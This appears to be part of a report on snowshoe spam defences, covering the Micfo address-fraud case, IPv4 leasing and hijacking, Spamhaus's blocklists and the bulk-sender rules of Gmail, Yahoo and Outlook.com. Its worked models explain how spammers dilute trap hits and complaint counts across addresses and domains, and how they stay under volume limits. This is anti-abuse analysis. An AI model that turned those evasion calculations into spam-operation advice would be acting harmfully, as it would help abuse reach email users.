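Micfo, a hosting company in Charleston, South Carolina, was one of Adconion's suppliers for several years before 2014, and Adconion was among its biggest clients. Micfo's owner, Amir Golestan, went to prison for defrauding the American Registry for Internet Numbers (ARIN), which allocates addresses in the United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean.

ARIN allocated addresses to applicants that could show they needed them, rather than to the highest bidder, and its checks became stricter as the supply ran down. The global pool of unallocated IPv4 addresses was empty by 2011 and ARIN's own by 2015. Micfo began by applying honestly. When it no longer qualified for more, Golestan created fake companies that he called "Channel Partners" to apply in its place, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Charleston County Man Sentenced to 5 Years in Federal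 Prison*. He also invented officers for these companies and submitted false documents in their names.

The sources give different totals for the addresses this produced. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) gives more than 735,000, the number that ARIN moved to revoke in 2018. Prosecutors quoted in ARIN's *Micfo's Amir Golestan Sentenced to 5 Years in Federal Prison* (2023) counted about 757,760, worth $9.9 million to $14.4 million. That is $13 to $19 per address. The appeals court's opinion, reprinted in the Fourth Circuit's *Appendix to Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025), gives about 1.3 million for Micfo and the Channel Partners together, perhaps because it counts more of Micfo's own allocations.

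Golestan sold some of the addresses through brokers for a profit of about $3.3 million. The scheme failed when he tried to sell another $6 million worth and ARIN blocked the transfer. He and Micfo pleaded guilty to 20 counts of wire fraud on the second day of their trial in November 2021. In September 2023 the judge sentenced him to five years in prison, ordered restitution of about $77,000 to ARIN, and made him and the company forfeit the $3.3 million and the rights to some of the addresses. The trial court held that the right to use and assign addresses is property, rejecting the defence's argument that addresses are not property and so can't be the object of wire fraud. The Fourth Circuit upheld the convictions in August 2025, and Golestan petitioned the Supreme Court.

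Golestan's crime was lying to ARIN, the address registry, and the case against him did not depend on what anyone did with the addresses. The evidence linking them to spam comes mostly from press reports. CyberScoop's *Cloud company CEO accused of orchestrating million-dollar IP fraud scheme* reported that spammers later used them, and iTnews' *IP address fraud gets Micfo boss a five-year sentence* reported that he often resold addresses to spammers. Adconion was a client before 2014, but the appeals court says only that the fraud had begun "by 2014", so it is unclear whether Adconion used any of the fraudulently obtained addresses. Still, Golestan received a far heavier punishment for deceiving ARIN than the Adconion employees faced for their part in sending 10 billion messages.

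### Leasing a block today

Few spammers now need to forge a letter or invent a company to get a block of addresses, because they can lease one. The holder provides the addresses without an internet connection, and the customer has a hosting or cloud company announce them. The network engineer Owen DeLong (2023) wrote on the NANOG list that snowshoe spammers had been the "earliest and most prolific adopters" of such leasing. DeLong gave no data, and added that some leasing agencies demand a proper justification from customers and have strong policies against abuse.

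Honest companies have good reasons to lease too. *From Scarcity to Opportunity* (Degen, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the wait for a new block was 498 days at the European registry, 615 at ARIN and 1,417 at the Latin American registry. A lease can start almost at once and last as little as a month. The registries neither explicitly allow nor forbid leasing. Because the block stays registered to its holder, the customer's name need not appear in the public records. The spammers Linford described had to set up a shell company for each block to get similar cover.

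Leasing is also cheap. *IPv4 Lease Price Trends & Predictions for 2025* (2025), from the leasing platform IPXO, gives a rate of about $0.40 per address per month, or $102 for a /24. The broker IPv4Center (2026) quoted $150 a month for a /24 in March 2026, against $4,746 to buy one. At $150 each, nine blocks would cost $1,350 a month, about a fiftieth of the 2009 price. But the 2009 sellers also supplied bandwidth, promised replacements and had found providers that would tolerate the mail, so the two prices are not directly comparable. At the $150 rate, an operator who sends 1,000 messages a day from each address pays about 2 cents per thousand messages for the addresses alone.

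Buying has become cheaper as well. *What happened to IP Addresses in 2024?* (Huston, 2025) reports that the price of an address doubled during 2021, peaked at the start of 2022 and had since fallen by 35%. The average price in April 2026 was $19.56, 35% less than a year before, according to *IPv4 Market Report* (Akdeniz, 2026). According to a 2026 article on CircleID, when sale prices drop, some holders lease out their blocks instead of selling them, and the extra supply lowers lease prices a quarter or two later. Most of these figures come from companies that earn money from the trade.

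No public register of leased address blocks exists, so *Sublet Your Subnet* (Du, Fontugne and colleagues, 2024) inferred which blocks were leased. It counted blocks that a holder had assigned to somebody else and that reached the internet through a network with no known connection to the holder. In April 2024 there were 47,318, which was 4.1% of all announced blocks but only 0.9% of the addresses. In a check against blocks of known status, 98% of the leases the method identified were real, and it found 82% of the real ones. The paper concluded that leased space was five times as likely to be abused as other space. *The Threat Landscape of IP Leasing in the RPKI Era* (Li, Xu and Chung) applied the same method to earlier records and found that the number of leased blocks had risen from about 35,000 to 45,000 in four years.

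Degen and colleagues checked address blocks against a large collection of public blocklists and found that, in February 2025, leased blocks were 2.89 times as likely to be flagged as other blocks. They also registered with five brokers under their real names to see how the marketplaces worked. One gave them access immediately, while the others asked for company details, a signed agreement or an explanation of what the addresses were for.

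Neither ratio measures snowshoe spam, because spam lists supplied only about 4% of the entries in Degen and colleagues' collection, and most of the rest concerned anonymising services, attacks and malware. The method can also mistake a hijacked block for a leased one, which would make leasing look worse than it is. The vast majority of leased blocks appear to be clean, so a receiver that refused mail from all of them would mostly be refusing honest tenants. On the strictest list in the study, which aims for no false positives, fewer than 0.5% of either leased or non-leased blocks were flagged on any day.

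### The network that called itself NTT

Hijacking continued after leasing became cheap. On 4 December 2026, Spamhaus' *The NTT network that isn't NTT* described a network that had been announcing about 150,000 hijacked addresses since early November. Every network that announces routes has a number, and this one's was AS214432. It was registered as "ZLIDC" until October, when somebody renamed it "NTT-Communications-Corporation" after the Japanese telecommunications company, which had no connection to the network.

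Spamhaus noticed because one of its systems monitors the global routing tables for large blocks that appear or reappear. From 9 November, a series of dormant blocks with no obvious connection to one another came back into use, some for only a few hours. Two of them were /16s that belong to the engineering company Siemens. A /16 holds 65,536 addresses, so the two account for nearly 90% of the total.

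Spamhaus traced the old name to a company incorporated in Britain in 2024 and controlled by a resident of China. A Swiss firm sponsored the network's registration, and a Dutch firm called Darkness Reigns connected it to the rest of the internet through Cogent, a large American carrier. The British company's website offers "residential" servers and hosting with many addresses for search-engine optimisation. Spamhaus said that such a business would need far more investment if it rented or bought its addresses legitimately. Leasing 150,000 addresses would cost about $60,000 a month at the 2025 rate, and buying them would cost $2.9 million at the average price in April 2026.

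A holder can guard against this by publishing a cryptographically signed statement of which networks may announce its block, through the Resource Public Key Infrastructure. Other networks can then reject announcements that don't match. These statements help only where networks check them. Li and colleagues found that they cover just over half of IPv4 blocks.

*Spamhaus Lists 150,000 Hijacked IPs From a Fake NTT Network* (Touil, 2026) reports that Spamhaus notified Darkness Reigns, Siemens and Cogent on 12 November. None had replied when Spamhaus published its findings more than three weeks later. By then, Spamhaus had added the IP ranges to two of its own lists.

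## How did Spamhaus change its blocklists?

Until the autumn of 2009, Spamhaus listed snowshoe senders by hand. Its researchers investigate and write each entry in the Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL). MailChannels guessed that how quickly a sender was listed depended on whether anyone was "awake and ready to hit the button". An operator with 50 small blocks of addresses and a supply of shell companies could replace addresses faster than the researchers could list them. In December 2009 Spamhaus wrote that it had needed a "better, quicker way" to list them.

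Spamhaus had announced its solution, CSS, two months earlier. CSS is a list of addresses sending snowshoe spam, which an automatic system detects and publishes without waiting for a researcher. Spamhaus developed it with the operators of the CBL, an automatic list of infected machines that relies on spamtraps, so some of its developers had already automated botnet detection. Spamhaus made CSS part of the SBL instead of publishing it separately, so, as Word to the Wise pointed out, every mail server that already consulted the SBL would start using CSS automatically.

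### How an address gets onto CSS and off it

Spamhaus keeps the exact rules secret but says that a listing always results from several events and rules of thumb. Word to the Wise, which did not know the criteria either, described the signs of a snowshoe range: many addresses send identical messages, the same text appears under changing sender domains, hostnames keep changing, and mail for very different products clearly comes from one template. None of these is a problem by itself. The article calls a spamtrap hit "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a listing, although a hit can start an investigation.

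Spreading mail across many addresses works less well against rules like these than against a simple threshold. If 20 neighbouring addresses all send the same advertisement, anyone who receives mail from several of them can see the resemblance, and using 40 addresses only creates more matches.

Some of the clues are obscure. After CSS wrongly listed the NANOG mailing list's own server, Levine (2025) gave an example in *FYI*, a message to the list. The clue was a link to a domain that shares name servers (the servers that answer DNS queries about a domain) with phishing links. Millions of innocent domains can share one provider's name servers. Levine said Spamhaus knows this, so the clue presumably counts for little on its own.

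Spamhaus's *Extended CSS (eCSS)* describes the fuller records behind the public list. Each record gives the times of the first detection, the latest detection and the entry's expiry. It can also include the hostname that the sender gave in its HELO command, a sample subject line and the number of a rule that contributed to the listing. The rule number is only a reference for Spamhaus's engineers.

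For IPv4, each CSS entry covers one address, so a mistake by the automatic system affects one sender instead of a block of 256. A lookup that matches CSS returns 127.0.0.3, while an ordinary SBL entry returns 127.0.0.2. A cautious mail administrator can therefore reject all mail from addresses on the hand-made list but only raise the spam score of mail that matches CSS. Spamhaus rebuilds the data behind these lookups every five minutes, according to the SBL answers in its *Frequently asked questions*.

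CSS entries normally expire three days after the last detection, though chronic abuse can extend this, according to Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*. In 2009, Spamhaus removed each entry a few days after both the address and its near neighbours had stopped sending snowshoe spam.

The neighbour rule kept an address listed while nearby addresses were still sending, which made it harder to rotate through a block. Suppose an operator used 32 of the 256 addresses in a /24 each day, returning to each address every eight days. If entries expired after three days regardless of the neighbours, every address would be clean again before its next use. Under the neighbour rule, an operator whose addresses were all detected could run out of clean ones after eight days. The rule that Spamhaus publishes today mentions only the last detection.

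The owner of a listed address can also ask Spamhaus to remove it. Spamhaus grants these requests quickly and without questions, up to a limit, but relists the address at once if it detects the problem again. This helps an administrator who has repaired a hacked server, but a spammer gains only the time until the next detection. Spamhaus doesn't provide samples of the offending mail, so an owner may struggle to find the cause. In December 2025, Spamhaus added a troubleshooting step for CSS listings to its lookup tool (Spamhaus, *New Feature*, 2025).

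### From single addresses to whole operations

CSS works alongside four other Spamhaus datasets. One, the Register of Known Spam Operations (ROKSO), is a set of files on spammers, and the other three are lists that receivers or networks can use to block traffic.

| Dataset | What an entry covers | Who or what creates it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | One IPv4 address, or an IPv6 block of /64 or larger | Automatic rules | Usually three days after the last detection |
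| SBL | An address or a range | Researchers | When the host has fixed the problem and Spamhaus agrees |
| ROKSO | A spam operation | Researchers | After a review, which requires six months without spam |
| DROP (Don't Route Or Peer) | A range that professional spammers or criminals use | Spamhaus, from SBL entries | When Spamhaus removes the SBL entry |
| Domain Blocklist (DBL) | A domain and all its subdomains | Mostly automatic rules | When the domain stops matching the rules |

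CSS helps researchers decide where to look. When several CSS entries appear close together, a researcher can examine the registration records and hostnames of the surrounding range, then put the whole range on the SBL. The listing can include addresses that have not sent anything yet, because Spamhaus's published policy covers any address that appears to be under a spammer's control or available for a spammer's use. The grounds for listing include snowshoe ranges "with poor or frequently changing identification", so the shell companies and anonymous registrations that operators used to hide their connections could count against them.

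Getting off the SBL is harder than getting off CSS. Spamhaus emails the network or hosting company responsible for the address, and only that company can request removal. For a spammer's dedicated server, Spamhaus expects the host to disconnect the machine, clear its DNS records and remove the customer's registration. In December 2009 Spamhaus reported that many hosts had noticed the new listings and ended their contracts with snowshoe customers.

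If a host ignores Spamhaus's notices, or repeatedly claims to have removed a spammer who keeps coming back, Spamhaus may, as a last resort, list the host's own infrastructure, wider ranges of its addresses or its entire network. This pressures the host by putting its other customers' business at risk, not just the spammer's rent, but those customers' mail can be blocked in the meantime.

ROKSO tracks spammers even when they move to new networks. Word to the Wise's *ROKSO* (2013) describes it as a list of groups that more than three networks have disconnected for spamming. Internet providers and bulk-mailing companies often check it before accepting a customer. Researchers put a lot of work into each record, and they don't publish everything they find. In every case Word to the Wise knew of, a group that got off the list had either left email altogether or radically changed its business.

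However, a provider can use the register to turn away a spammer only if it knows who the customer is, and some spammers, allegedly including Michael Persaud, signed up under an alias.

DROP is for address ranges so bad that a network should refuse all traffic to and from them, not just mail. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* describes it as a "tiny subset" of the SBL and recommends it to large networks that carry traffic for others. Networks can also use it to vet new customers who bring their own addresses. Hijacked blocks, like those of the false NTT network, are obvious candidates because the rightful holder isn't using them for anything a receiver would miss.

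The market in leased addresses changed how Spamhaus decides which address blocks belong on DROP. From 2012 it kept two lists. DROP covered blocks that a registry had allocated directly to criminals, and eDROP covered blocks that criminals had obtained from another holder. Cautious networks could choose to use DROP alone. Spamhaus (2024) explained that the distinction no longer made sense because most organisations now leased their addresses through brokers. On 10 April 2024 it merged the lists and began to consider only who was using a block, regardless of how they had acquired it.

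### Following the advertised domain

The domain list catches messages by the domains they link to, which messages from unrelated addresses may share. Most spam links to a web page where the reader can take up the offer, so hundreds of addresses may all advertise one domain. Spamhaus launched the list on 1 March 2010, after testing it for much of 2009. Spamhaus' *Approaching 100% spam block* (2010) explained that spammers were using "tremendous numbers of domains for short intervals" to get mail past filters that read a message's contents.

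Because speed mattered here too, Spamhaus republished the DBL every 120 seconds, using domains from mail that reached its spamtraps. Spamhaus' *One year anniversary of the DBL brings a new zone* (2011) reported that domains were being listed 60 seconds after detection. Each entry covers all of a domain's subdomains, so a spammer can't escape by creating thousands of names under a single registration. New registrations cost money, and registrars working with Spamhaus disabled hundreds of thousands of spammers' domains in the list's first year.

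Spammers began hiding their links behind URL shorteners such as bit.ly, which honest senders also use. Spamhaus gave abused shorteners a separate reply code and let each receiver decide whether to block them.

Spamhaus also shares data from its domain list among its own systems. This can add more domains to that list or IP addresses to the other lists, according to the domain-list answers in Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*.

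### One campaign through all the lists

The invented campaign from earlier in the report sends 10 million messages from 2,000 addresses in eight blocks, and about 98 of those addresses hit a spamtrap. If CSS listed only addresses that hit traps, it would barely affect the campaign on its own, because those 98 send only 5% of the mail and some of it arrives before they are listed. CSS could do much better if its rules also caught nearby addresses that sent matching mail but hit no traps. Spamhaus doesn't disclose how often CSS lists such addresses.

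The domain list can affect more of the mail. Suppose the operator advertises 200 domains, each in 50,000 messages. Each domain then averages half a trap hit, and about 79 get at least one. If one hit were enough to list a domain, those 79 entries would cover 39% of the campaign, although again only the messages still to come. Spamhaus requires a domain to match several criteria. To reduce the share to 5%, the operator would have to register 2,000 domains for the same campaign.

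Next, a researcher notices that each block contains about a dozen CSS entries and that obscure companies rent all eight blocks, for about $63,000 a month at the price quoted in 2009. Spamhaus adds an SBL entry for each /24, so the listings now cover every address in the campaign, including the 1,902 that never sent mail to a spam trap. Spamhaus notifies the hosts, and most of them disconnect the customer. One host does nothing for several weeks, so Spamhaus extends the listing to more of that host's addresses.

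The researcher also finds that several of the shell companies share a mailbox with an operation already on ROKSO, and adds the eight ranges to that operation's record. The next host the operator approaches checks ROKSO and refuses the order. The operator then leases a block of 4,096 addresses from a broker under a new name and uses it only for spam. Once Spamhaus works out who is using the block, it adds the whole range to the SBL and DROP. Networks that apply DROP stop carrying any traffic from the range, so the operator can't use it to send them mail or serve them web pages.

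Each step depends on someone or something making the right connection. If the operator had used a new mailbox for every company and scattered the addresses in blocks of eight, the researcher would have had much less evidence.

### What CSS covers now

Spamhaus changed what CSS stands for from Composite Snow-Shoe to Combined Spam Sources. The new name was in use by November 2022, when Spamhaus Technology's *Additional protection with an expanding Email Spam IPs Dataset* (2022) announced an expansion. False positives later interrupted that expansion. The initials and the reply code stayed the same, so mail servers didn't need new settings.

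The name reflects a wider purpose, and Spamhaus's current policy describes CSS as a list of addresses "involved in sending low-reputation email". CSS still mostly targets fixed senders such as snowshoe operations, but an address may also be listed because of a hacked or badly configured server, or a neglected mailing list. A company that finds its address there therefore can't conclude that Spamhaus considers it a snowshoe spammer.

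CSS entries come only from traffic on port 25, which mail servers use to pass messages to one another. Other Spamhaus lists cover most home connections and infected machines. Receivers can also use CSS after accepting a message. Spamhaus suggests checking the earlier servers named in the message's headers and the addresses that host its links, which could reveal a listed machine even if the server that delivered the message is not listed.

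CSS usually holds 2 to 4 million entries, at least 50 times as many as the SBL's 30,000 to 40,000, although one SBL entry can cover thousands of addresses. Spamhaus adds 300,000 to 400,000 entries to CSS each day, so if the list's size is roughly stable, an entry stays on it for an average of 5 to 13 days. Entries normally expire after three days, so Spamhaus must detect many of these addresses again while they are still listed.

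### Why IPv6 needed a different rule

A list of single addresses cannot work for IPv6, because even one customer's /64 holds more addresses than a spammer could use up. According to CircleID's *Why DNS Blacklists Don't Work for IPv6 Networks*, a spammer sending a billion messages a second, each from a new address, would take almost 600 years to go through one /64.

Spamhaus (2011) called this "spread spectrum" spamming and warned that it could also damage the domain name system. DNS servers keep recent answers in memory to avoid repeating lookups. If every message came from a new address, every blocklist check would need a new lookup, and the answers could fill that memory and push out useful ones. Spamhaus planned a new way to publish IPv6 lists to prevent this. It also expected email to be one of the last uses of the internet to move fully to IPv6, because even a large mail service needs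 few addresses.

CSS now lists IPv6 senders by the /64 or a larger block. Internet standards advise providers to give each customer at least one /64, so in principle a listing affects only one customer. But CircleID's *Running DNSBLs in an IPv6 World* (2012) noted that a hosting company might assign a /64 to one server, a rack of servers or a whole data centre. If customers share a /64, one spammer can get all of them listed. Spamhaus tells customers in that position to ask their provider for a /64 of their own.

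Some customers have much more than a /64. Registry guidelines allow a provider to give one site a /48, which contains 65,536 /64s. If the operator in the example spread 10 million messages evenly over a /48, each /64 would send about 150. The campaign would still hit about 100 traps, but more than nine times out of ten, no two hits would come from the same /64. A defender who counted by /64 would then see about 100 sources with one hit each, and would have to count by /48 to see all the hits together.

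CSS can list a larger block when a very large number of /64s in the same network send spam. Spamhaus says the list could otherwise become too big to use, and that larger entries make it much harder for spammers to "game the system". It does not publish how many /64s are needed or how large a listing can get. As in IPv4, listing a larger block risks more false positives.

Combining addresses this way removes the benefit of spreading mail within one customer's block. In the earlier model, a campaign's trap hits are divided among N sources. If the operator has a single /64, N is 1, however many of its addresses send mail. If the operator has a /48 and Spamhaus widens the listing to cover it, N is also 1.

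The operator can still spread mail across providers. Suppose the same campaign uses ten servers at each of 200 hosting companies, and each server has its own /64. The 2,000 blocks average 0.05 trap hits each, the same as the 2,000 IPv4 addresses did. Even if Spamhaus counted hits by network, each network would average only half a hit, and about 18 of the 200 would have two or more. Ten bad /64s in a network are also unlikely to widen a listing. Having to open and pay for 2,000 servers limits the operator more than the supply of addresses does, but the servers' positions in the address space do not connect them. A defender would need another shared trait, such as the domain that the messages advertise.

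## How did Gmail, Yahoo and Microsoft change the way they judge senders?

Gmail and Yahoo since 2024, and Microsoft's Outlook.com since 2025, have required large senders to show that they have the right to use the domain in a message's From line. Anyone can write any domain there, so a receiver needs this authentication to know that the domain is genuine. It can then add up everything sent under that domain, even if the messages come from unrelated IP addresses. An operator who sends under one domain now gains much less from using many IP addresses, but can still spread the mail over many domains.

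### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC each prove

An email names its sender in at least two places. Readers see the From line but rarely see the return address, which receives any error reports. The two can contain different domains.

SPF covers the return address. A pass proves that the connecting server is on the list that the domain's owner publishes, but it doesn't verify the From line.

DKIM covers the message itself. The sending system signs it with a secret key and names the signing domain in the signature. The receiver checks the signature using the matching public key from that domain's DNS records. A pass proves that somebody with the domain's key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. Yahoo's *FAQs* describes this as tying a message "verifiably with a specific handler". The handler may be a mailing company rather than the business in the From line.

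DMARC checks these results against the domain the reader sees in the From line. A message passes only if that domain matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, which is called alignment. *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026* (Satish M, 2026) gives the example of an online retailer that changes mailing platforms. The new platform signs the mail with its own domain. The messages pass SPF and DKIM but fail DMARC because neither result is for the retailer's domain.

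### Adding up mail from many addresses

Suppose the operator in the earlier example puts one domain on all 10 million messages. The domain's SPF record can cover all 2,000 sending addresses, and its DKIM signature works from any of them. A receiver that sees all the mail can record every message, complaint and trap hit under that domain. In the earlier formula, λ = pM/N, N is now the number of domains, which is 1, so all 100 trap hits count against the same sender, even if the operator rents another 2,000 addresses.

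Gmail tracks volume, recipients' feedback and sending limits for each domain and each IP address, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines*. A domain that uses up its quota may not affect others on the same address, but if the address uses up its own quota, every domain sending from it has to stop.

Yahoo identifies a sender by the authenticated domain or the domain in the From line when it enforces its rules. It used to offer senders complaint reports for an IP address or range, but now sends them only for DKIM domains. In October 2025, the email blog Spam Resource (2025) reported that Yahoo had also begun showing senders the complaint rate and the volume of mail reaching inboxes for each DKIM domain.

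Yahoo still considers the reputation of the IP address, the network it belongs to and the links in the message. It rejects some mail because Spamhaus has listed the sending address, according to *How to avoid Yahoo's spam folder*, a guide from Resend, which sends email for other businesses. A snowshoe operator therefore needs both IP addresses and domains with good reputations.

Yahoo tells senders that DMARC mainly stops other people from forging their domain. Spammers can still authenticate domains of their own, so an operator with 2,000 domains can spread its mail across 2,000 authenticated identities. Spamhaus' *Sender Guidelines* treats authentication as only one of the signals that shape a sender's reputation. Defenders can also look for spam domains with similar DNS records.

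### The bulk-sender rules

Gmail began requiring some form of authentication in 2022. In October 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced stricter rules for bulk senders. Kumaran, who managed Gmail's security products, wrote that many large senders had badly configured systems in which attackers could easily hide. Yahoo adopted similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft followed 15 months after those rules took effect.

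| | Gmail | Yahoo | Outlook.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of enforcement | February 2024 | February 2024 | 5 May 2025 |
| Who counts as a bulk sender | About 5,000 messages or more in 24 hours to personal accounts | A "significant volume", with no published figure | About 5,000 messages or more a day to consumer accounts |
| How the provider counts volume | By primary domain, including subdomains | By authenticated domain or From domain | By From domain, with subdomains added to the primary domain |
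| Authentication for bulk senders | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Complaint rate | Below 0.1% advised, and never 0.3% or more | Below 0.1% advised, with enforcement above 0.3% | No limit in the announced rules |
| Unsubscribing from marketing mail | One click, honoured within 48 hours | An unsubscribe header, honoured within two days | A visible, working link recommended |

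All three providers accept a DMARC policy of "none", with which a domain owner asks receivers to take no special action when mail fails DMARC, but a bulk sender's own mail still has to pass. For now, the sender's From domain has to match either the SPF domain or the DKIM domain, but Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says Gmail will probably require it to match both eventually.

The unsubscribe rules took effect in June 2024. For one-click unsubscribing, the sender puts a web address in a hidden header. When the reader clicks the unsubscribe button, the mail program sends a request to that address, so the reader doesn't have to visit a web page. Resend notes that Yahoo, unlike Google, also accepts a header that lets the request be sent by email. Receipts, password resets and similar messages are exempt.

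Google's penalties depend on which rule a bulk sender breaks. If the sender's mail lacks proper authentication, reverse DNS, encryption in transit or standard formatting, Gmail may refuse it temporarily, reject it permanently or put it in the spam folder. Breaking the complaint or unsubscribe rules makes the sender ineligible for "mitigation", Google's help with delivery problems. A sender whose complaint rate exceeds 0.3% becomes eligible again after seven consecutive days below that level. Complaints also affect filtering directly, and a bulk sender's delivery starts to suffer when its complaint rate exceeds 0.1%.

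In November 2025, Google began to increase enforcement, temporarily or permanently rejecting more mail. A year later, the requirements were almost the same as in 2024, but Satish M warned marketers that mistakes that once sent mail to the spam folder could now stop it from arriving at all.

Before enforcement began, Microsoft changed its penalty for mail that failed its new requirements. *Outlook.com New Requirements for High‐Volume Senders* said on 2 April 2025 that failing mail would first go to the junk folder and would be rejected from a later, unspecified date. Puneeth added a note to *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (2025) on 29 April saying that the treatment of failing mail had changed. BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported that outright rejection began on 5 May. However, Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still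 describes the junk folder as the first step, so it isn't clear how consistently Outlook.com rejects failing mail.

In November 2026, Spamhaus began gradually requiring every sending IP address, regardless of volume, to have a valid HELO name, a reverse DNS record and a forward record that matches it. An operator with 2,000 addresses therefore has to configure all of them. But the snowshoe servers Spamhaus described in 2009 already gave their hostnames correctly, and software can create the records in bulk.

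Google's published results mostly measure authentication. Kumaran reported that the 2022 requirement cut unauthenticated messages to Gmail users by 75%. *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, by Valimail, which sells authentication services, repeats Google's results for the 2024 rules: a 65% reduction in unauthenticated messages, 265 billion fewer of them in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders following good security practices. Gmail blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day in 2023, so it would have taken about 18 days to block 265 billion.

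These are large changes, but they don't show how much spam the rules prevented. A spammer who started authenticating mail would reduce the number of unauthenticated messages without sending any less spam. Valimail counted 2.5 million domains that adopted authentication or DMARC in the first 60 days of 2024, some of which may belong to spammers. Yahoo and Microsoft do not seem to have published comparable results.

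### Why complaint rates are harder to dilute

Dividing a campaign among more domains reduces the number of complaints about each domain, but not the complaint rate. If 1% of recipients report the mail as spam, one domain that sends a million messages gets 10,000 complaints, while 500 domains that send 2,000 messages each get about 20 apiece. The rate is 1% in both cases, more than three times the limit.

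A provider needs enough mail from a domain to measure its complaint rate reliably. Suppose that 1% of a spammer's recipients complain, compared with 0.1% of an honest sender's. After 100 messages, a single complaint puts a domain over the 0.3% limit, which would happen to about 63% of the spammer's domains and 10% of honest ones. After 1,000 messages, about 99% of the spammer's domains would be over the limit, but only 2% of honest ones. A domain that sends very little can therefore avoid a reliable judgement for a while, unless the provider combines results from several days or several domains.

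In Twilio's *Ask the Expert*, Yahoo Mail product manager Clea Moore explains that Yahoo's complaint rate includes only messages delivered to the inbox. If Yahoo puts 8,000 of a sender's 10,000 messages in the spam folder and ten people complain about the 2,000 in the inbox, the rate is 0.5%. Dividing by all 10,000 would give 0.1%, so a sender's rate would look better as Yahoo filtered more of its mail.

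Senders can still lower their complaint rate by list-washing, and those who keep it below 0.3% this way are unlikely to be penalized under the limit, even if nobody on their list asked for the mail.

### Does a limit of 5,000 messages invite dilution?

Google publishes the volume at which its bulk rules apply, so a sender could try to stay just below it on each of many domains. GMass, which sells software for sending unsolicited sales messages, told customers they were unlikely to reach the threshold of 5,000 messages a day, partly because the count covers only messages to personal Gmail accounts and many of their targets use business accounts on Google Workspace. GMass said the count applied to a single sending address, but Google applies it to the sender's whole domain.

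Senders can't avoid the limit by splitting their mail across subdomains either. In Google's example, a company sends 2,500 messages from solarmora.com and 2,500 from promotions.solarmora.com. Google adds them together and treats the company as a bulk sender. A domain that reaches the limit on one day is permanently classed as a bulk sender.

Microsoft also counts mail from subdomains toward the primary domain's total. When a reader asked whether its definition was similar to Google's, including the permanent status, Microsoft replied "That is correct" but explained only how it treats subdomains. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* adds that once a domain reaches the limit, all its mail must meet the requirements, but doesn't mention any way to lose bulk status.

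Yahoo keeps its limit for bulk senders secret, as blocklist operators do with their spamtrap thresholds. Yahoo's Marcel Becker advised any organisation that regularly sends mass mail to consider itself a bulk sender, according to Mailgun, another email-sending company. Yahoo counts forged messages toward the volume of the domain they imitate, so a small company could become a bulk sender because of somebody else's spam. Yahoo also uses message content and IP addresses when checking whether senders comply.

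Google counts each separately registered domain on its own, so a spammer with 200 of them could send 980,000 messages a day to Gmail, 4,900 from each, without any domain reaching the 5,000 that would make it a bulk sender. Staying below that limit exempts the spammer only from using both SPF and DKIM, setting up DMARC and offering one-click unsubscribing, all of which are easy to automate. Small senders still need SPF or DKIM, valid forward and reverse DNS, an encrypted connection and standard formatting, and they must keep complaints below 0.3%. Their mail also still goes through Gmail's filters.

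Yahoo also applies its minimum authentication standard, DNS requirements and complaint limit to every sender. Outlook.com's main authentication requirements apply to large senders, so staying small may help more there. But Microsoft requires senders of any size to have reverse DNS and offer a clear way to unsubscribe, and it may refuse connections from IP addresses that change, as many home users' addresses do.

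Dilution helps a sender less against Google's volume limit than against a spamtrap threshold, because crossing the limit, unlike crossing the threshold, doesn't by itself get the sender blocked. Dilution also has a drawback. Google treats a domain as "new", however old it is, if it has not sent more than 5,000 messages in a day to personal Gmail accounts since the start of 2024. If the operator later needs to send more mail from such a domain, Google enforces its bulk rules on a faster timetable.

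### What a new domain costs a spammer

A provider knows almost nothing about a new domain or address, and some belong to spammers. Limiting how much new senders can send at first reduces the damage spammers do before complaints arrive. Google advises senders to begin with a small volume to interested recipients and increase it slowly, and even more slowly if they send a lot of mail. Suddenly doubling the volume can lead to limits or a worse reputation. When a sender exceeds its quota, Gmail usually returns error 4.7.28, and Google recommends waiting at least ten minutes before trying again with a single connection.

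Yahoo warns that a sudden spike in mail volume can make a sender look hacked. If Yahoo won't accept a new sender's mail, the sender can ask for a review, but even a favourable review doesn't guarantee that the mail will reach the inbox.

Neither company gives a starting allowance, so the figures in this example are invented. An established domain sends Gmail a million messages a day with few complaints. A competitor wants to send the same number from 500 new domains, each with its own IP address, so each domain must reach 2,000 a day. Suppose Gmail accepts 100 messages from each new domain on the first day and 20% more each day after that.

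| End of day | Total from the established domain | Total from 500 new domains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 50,000 |
| 6 | 6 million | 500,000 |
| 12 | 12 million | 2 million |
| 17 | 17 million | 5.3 million |

The new domains together reach a million messages a day on day 18. None ever sends more than 5,000 in a day, so the operation avoids Google's bulk-sender rules. If the recipients want the mail, the operation's owner loses only some time.

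Now suppose that the 500 domains send spam and 1% of recipients complain. After six days, each domain has sent about 1,000 messages, enough for Gmail to detect that almost all the domains are over the complaint limit. If Gmail then blocks them, the operator has delivered only half a million messages and needs 500 more domains. At an assumed $10 per domain, replacing them costs $5,000, or about $10 per thousand messages delivered. The IP addresses would cost much less, since two /24 blocks could be leased for $300 a month at the price quoted in March 2026.

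An operator can avoid the wait by starting new domains every day, but sending a million messages daily would use up about 1,000 domains and cost roughly $10,000 a day.

Limits on new senders are expensive for spammers only if Gmail blocks their domains quickly. If an operator removed enough likely complainers from its list to keep complaints at 0.2%, and Gmail found no other reason to block the mail, a domain could keep sending 2,000 messages a day. Over a year it would send about 700,000, so its $10 registration would cost only 1.4 cents per thousand messages.

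The spammer in the 1% case would do much worse if Gmail recognised the 500 domains as one operation. On the first day the domains would send 50,000 messages and get about 500 complaints, far more than Gmail would need to judge them together. If Gmail blocked them all that evening, the spammer would have paid $100 per thousand messages.

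## What reveals that scattered senders belong to one operation?

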